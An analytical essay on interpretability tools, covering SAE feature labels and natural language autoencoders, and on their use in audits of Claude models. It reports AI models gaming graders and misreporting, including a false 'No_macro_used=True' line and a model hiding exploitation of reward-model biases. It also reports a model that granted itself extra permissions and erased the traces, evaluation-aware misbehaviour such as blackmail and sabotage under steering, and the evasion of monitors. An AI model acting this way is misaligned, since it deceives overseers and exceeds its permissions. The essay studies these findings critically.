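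Gerasimov and colleagues' results support a more optimistic view, at least for some features. Realists predict that different runs will keep finding the same units, and about half of the features in the study's main GPT-2 dictionaries recurred almost every time. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features still got high detection scores, as in Heap and colleagues' study, but few were stable. Stability therefore provides information about training that label scores may not.

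But stability doesn't prove that a feature is one of the network's own units. All the runs in a comparison share a training objective, so they can share its distortions. If the sparsity penalty rewards absorption, every run may produce a "plural nouns" feature that doesn't activate on "children". The feature would be reproducible, but its label would have the same exception each time. The size of the stable core also depends on the method. On the same layer, it was 52% with one method and 81% with another.

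The evidence suggests that a label carries over only in part. A feature's exact activations, thresholds and exceptions belong to one dictionary, so a record of a label's tests should name the model, layer and dictionary. If the feature is stable, its label is also a good hypothesis about the matching feature in another run, which researchers can check by repeating the tests there. An unstable feature may have no match to test.

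Researchers can also choose dictionaries whose features are more likely to recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on standard tests. Labelling a dictionary like this would take no more work than labelling one from a single run, and more of the labels should still apply to the next dictionary someone trains.

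## How labels have been used in audits of deployed models

Before a company releases a model, its researchers look for dangerous behaviour and try to explain what they find. Anthropic used feature labels for this in 2025, and in 2026 it added a method for generating written descriptions of the model's internal state directly. Like medical case reports, the published accounts can show that a label led investigators to a cause they then confirmed in another way, but not how often labels misled them, because nobody has a reason to write up every false lead. Outsiders can't repeat most of the tests because they don't have the models' weights.

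### Features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers trained an SAE on a partly trained version of the model. They then looked for features that were more active in the final version than in an early one on prompts that could lead the model to misbehave, such as a set of emails containing material for blackmail. Four of the features with the largest increases had the labels "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

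As usual, the evidence for these labels was the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes. The first feature is active on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes "fake" and "fraud". A language model labelled most features, but people wrote these four labels. The lists of rising features included "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names in schemas", so people also decided which changes mattered.

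None of the four labels mentions a test, but the researchers inferred that the features were part of "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that someone is testing it. To check this, they steered the model against 14 directions: the four features, six more features with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation.

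*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses a rise in misbehaviour from 0% to about 8% as its motivating example. This was the largest effect of any of these directions on one set of 100 prompts, and most of the others gave misbehaviour rates between 0% and 5%. All 14 directions made the model less likely to write that it was in a test. Steering with ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on such remarks and caused no misbehaviour, so the result isn't just damage from steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime.

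The link between the four features and misbehaviour was much weaker without steering. The researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those in which it wrote that it was in a test. In the remaining responses, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also considered whether the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought this less likely because the texts behind the labels are not about ethics. A third possibility is that the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" makes the model wary in general. With that feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", and wrote that this broke the rules. If the feature tracks fraud rather than tests, suppressing it should also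 make the model careless with real phishing emails.

### Persona labels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other features became less active during Sonnet 4.5's training. One responds to "mystical"-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and another to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took their decline as a sign that the model had really become better aligned. This inference rests on the kinds of text the features respond to and on their decline during training. A model could become less likely to play mystical characters without becoming safer, and the researchers did not report raising these features to see whether harmful behaviour came back.

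In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers steered models with a feature given a similar label, "misaligned persona", to test its effect on output. They also knew which models were misaligned, because they had made them that way. This is better evidence for a label than a decline in a feature's activity, though the models were research versions and not products about to be released. The tests still don't establish that the feature represents a persona. Raising a feature for cruel or cynical writing could have much the same effect, whether or not the model represents a character who writes that way.

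Google DeepMind's closest counterpart, its study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, did not rely on feature labels.

### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

SAE labels have a practical drawback for auditors, who have to guess which of many thousands of features to look at. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that does without a dictionary. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

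1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation vector **h** at one token and one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives **h** in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a vector **ĥ**.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make **ĥ** closer to **h**. The reconstructor learns from the error directly, while the verbalizer gets a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

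The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here **h̄** is the average activation vector. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

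When the researchers started with two exact copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style of these summaries. The explanations are readable and sound like reports of thoughts partly because the researchers started with summaries written that way.

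A feature label applies to every text on which its feature is active, so people can count its successes and failures. An NLA explanation describes one activation vector at one token, and the verbalizer may produce a different explanation the next time. Researchers can measure how reliable the method is on average, but not how often a particular explanation has been right.

### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

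A low reconstruction error shows that the explanation gave this particular reconstructor enough information to find roughly the right vector, but not that the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of an explanation with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first claim, the second could be false or missing without changing the error.

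Because the two copies train together, they could even converge on the wrong meaning for a phrase. Suppose the verbalizer writes "suspects a test" whenever a prompt looks artificial. The reconstructor would learn to turn that phrase into the vector for artificial prompts, and both would get good scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for secret codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording. But these checks would not catch a mistaken "suspects a test", because the mistake would remain in the French translation.

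*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs true text to reconstruct activations well, using a small Qwen model. The researchers started one NLA from deliberately implausible statements. Training made its statements only very slightly more plausible, and 99.3% were still implausible at the end, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA. In the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The larger Claude NLAs may do better, but the result shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its text is false.

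*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released NLA's own reconstructor to judge explanations. The reconstructor ranked the explanation of the right activation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original explanation above a version with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to tell from guessing. There were only 35 of these comparisons, and Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanation was true. Any errors already in the originals could have made them less likely to rank higher, so 60.2% may be too low.

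Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims about the input text harmed reconstruction slightly more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims unrelated to the text harmed it least. The effect was too noisy to rely on in single cases. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, although one would expect this effect to reduce it.

The false claims are often close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included a source that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore read explanations for themes. These checks all compared claims with the input text, which anyone can look up. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about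 what the model intends or believes.

### Tests with known answers

Explanations can still be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, and scores rose during training on all five for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model given the whole input text would probably do well on the same tasks, so these results are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other.

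*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has good evidence that the verbalizer does more than guess the input text and comment on it. Three versions of one model had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When all three were given the same text, the same natural language autoencoder gave a different answer for each, so the difference must have come from the activations.

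*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested tasks closer to auditing, in which Qwen3-8B had to infer the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. The model was usually more accurate when given a natural language autoencoder's explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. The explanations contained information that the model had computed but couldn't state in its answers.

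Longer training did not always help, though. Scores on mathematical reasoning and on the period of books rose early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Scores on identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that one activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a changed prompt would change behaviour. Auditors who ask why a model did something usually want to know what it would have done under different conditions.

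False claims are easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and the explanations became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs, along with SAE features and other tools, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. In the most convincing case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA explanations described the user, well before the answer began, as someone whose first language was really Russian. In five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later replied in and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

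This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. The discovery doesn't depend on the NLA being right about anything, so it is strong evidence that the explanations were useful. It is weaker evidence that the model had a belief about the user, because a direction that only makes Russian output more likely could have led to the same search.

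In a second case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations indicated that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because nothing earlier pointed to a plan, the researchers concluded only that the model had registered the conflict. Someone who only searched the explanations for "deception" might have concluded that the model had set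 out to deceive the user.

Claims about a model's motives are harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was given a task that forbade macros. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The line is plainly false, but the claim that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work comes from the NLA's output.

The researchers studied that kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a toy example. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations that mentioned the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors at a single token produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente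 and colleagues see this as evidence of a "latent belief", because an edit that mentions a penalty changes the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector might work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, which both readings predict. The effect is also fragile, since the original behaviour did not reappear in the public version of the model.

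### How often explanations mention a test

The audit's most quoted results concern evaluation awareness. For each transcript, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the response, and a language model judged whether each one mentioned a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one explanation did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions. The rate was below 1% on real conversations.

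These percentages depend heavily on the use of 50 explanations per transcript, because one positive explanation is enough for a transcript to count. If each explanation has an independent chance p of being positive, a transcript counts with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. A rate of 26% then requires only p = 0.6%, or about one explanation in 170. Independence is a simplifying assumption, but the calculation shows why 26% doesn't measure the strength or frequency of a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same point and recommend using the figures only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was even lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

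The comparison with real use is much more informative. Two of the researchers agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of 186 explanations. If the other 3% were all false positives and that rate held everywhere, the judge would count 78% of all transcripts. It counted fewer than 1% of real conversations, which rules that out, at least for ordinary chats.

The researchers also changed conditions that should affect a suspicion of being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from directions for "undergoing testing", and rewrote test prompts to sound natural. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the changes after rewriting were small enough to be noise.

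Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The rewritten chemistry question shows the problem, because it both sounds less like a test and looks less like an exam. Steering is a somewhat better check, since its directions came from prompts containing an explicit statement that a test was under way. But those directions could instead represent tests as a topic. Two of 50 real programming transcripts came out positive, and in both the user was designing evaluations, so the conversation was about tests even though the model was not being tested.

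### A model with a planted motive

Nobody knows the true motives of a released model, so Anthropic also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a motive that researchers had planted. Researchers had trained it on invented research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits all served to exploit biases in reward models.

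Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's output sometimes included the name of the invented study, although the NLA's training texts never mentioned it. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

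The researchers already knew the model's motive in this audit, so the successful runs are good evidence that explanations can reveal one. But an explanation that doesn't mention a motive is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Agents with an NLA failed in most runs, and NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The benchmark tested only one model, which did have the motive. Running the same agents on a harmless model would show how often they wrongly report one.

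### Labelled features in the 2026 system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using labelled features to search training transcripts in bulk. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that flags transcripts on which a chosen feature reaches the 99th percentile of its activations. The system found cases of strategic manipulation and of getting around security. If the percentile is calculated from the same transcripts, the system will flag 1% of them for each feature even when the model has done nothing wrong. With ten unrelated features it would flag nearly 10%. The flags therefore help reviewers choose which transcripts to read, but any evidence of wrongdoing has to come from the transcripts themselves.

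One of these features has the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label "vocabulary of dishonesty", which does not refer to emotion, fits that observation just as well. Some emotion labels were tested by their effects on the model's output. According to the same summary, vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. This supports a link between those vectors and caution, which an auditor can use whether or not "emotion" is the right word.

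NLAs served a similar purpose. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the traces, and that the NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. NLA explanations from Claude Opus 4.8's training also pointed to reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one.

Two system cards from June 2026 differ in their wording. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Researchers can check that claim by counting how often the representations separate the two. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". To support that claim, researchers would have to rule out, for instance,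 that the model merely represents the actions as something people often forbid. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, praises the card's honesty about its limits but makes a related complaint, that some of the card's reassuring verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

### "The model believed it was being tested"

The wording tends to get stronger as results reach more readers. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had tested features for fake and fictional content, while Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often understands when it's being tested". Transformer's headline was *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, though the article said more carefully that the model seemed to represent something artificial or test-like. Researchers also use strong wording. The abstract of the NLA paper describes cases where Claude "believed, but did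 not say" that it was in an evaluation.

The auditors have a reasonable case for using words like "belief". Nobody can observe a belief directly, in people or in models. Psychologists instead change conditions that ought to change the belief and check whether several measures respond, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the same. Asking the model whether it was in a test might have prompted it to work out an answer it had not considered before, and a deceptive model could have lied. Ordinary words also help investigators think of causes. The phrase "the user is really Russian" suggested a search of the training data, which a list of numbered features might not have done.

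How much the word "believed" claims is easier to see when the sentence is split into parts.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Explanations mention tests more often during tests than in real use | Counts on 16 evaluations and several kinds of real traffic |
| The model's activations differ between tests and real use | The same counts, because the verbalizer sees only activations |
| The difference is about being in a test, not about artificial prompts or tests as a topic | Some support from steering; rewritten prompts change several things at once |
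| The model behaves differently because of it | The three manipulations measured awareness, not misbehaviour; Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more on some prompts when researchers suppressed related directions |

The first two claims have strong support. A writer who uses the word "believed" also asserts the third, and most readers will assume the fourth, since people act on their beliefs. The evidence for the fourth comes mainly from a different model, and from features labelled as being about fakes and fiction. Auditors could check the third claim by comparing real requests that look artificial, such as an exam question pasted in by a student, with tests that look completely natural. If the explanations mention a test when the prompt is the student's question but not when it is the natural-looking test, "the prompt looks like an exam" is the better label.
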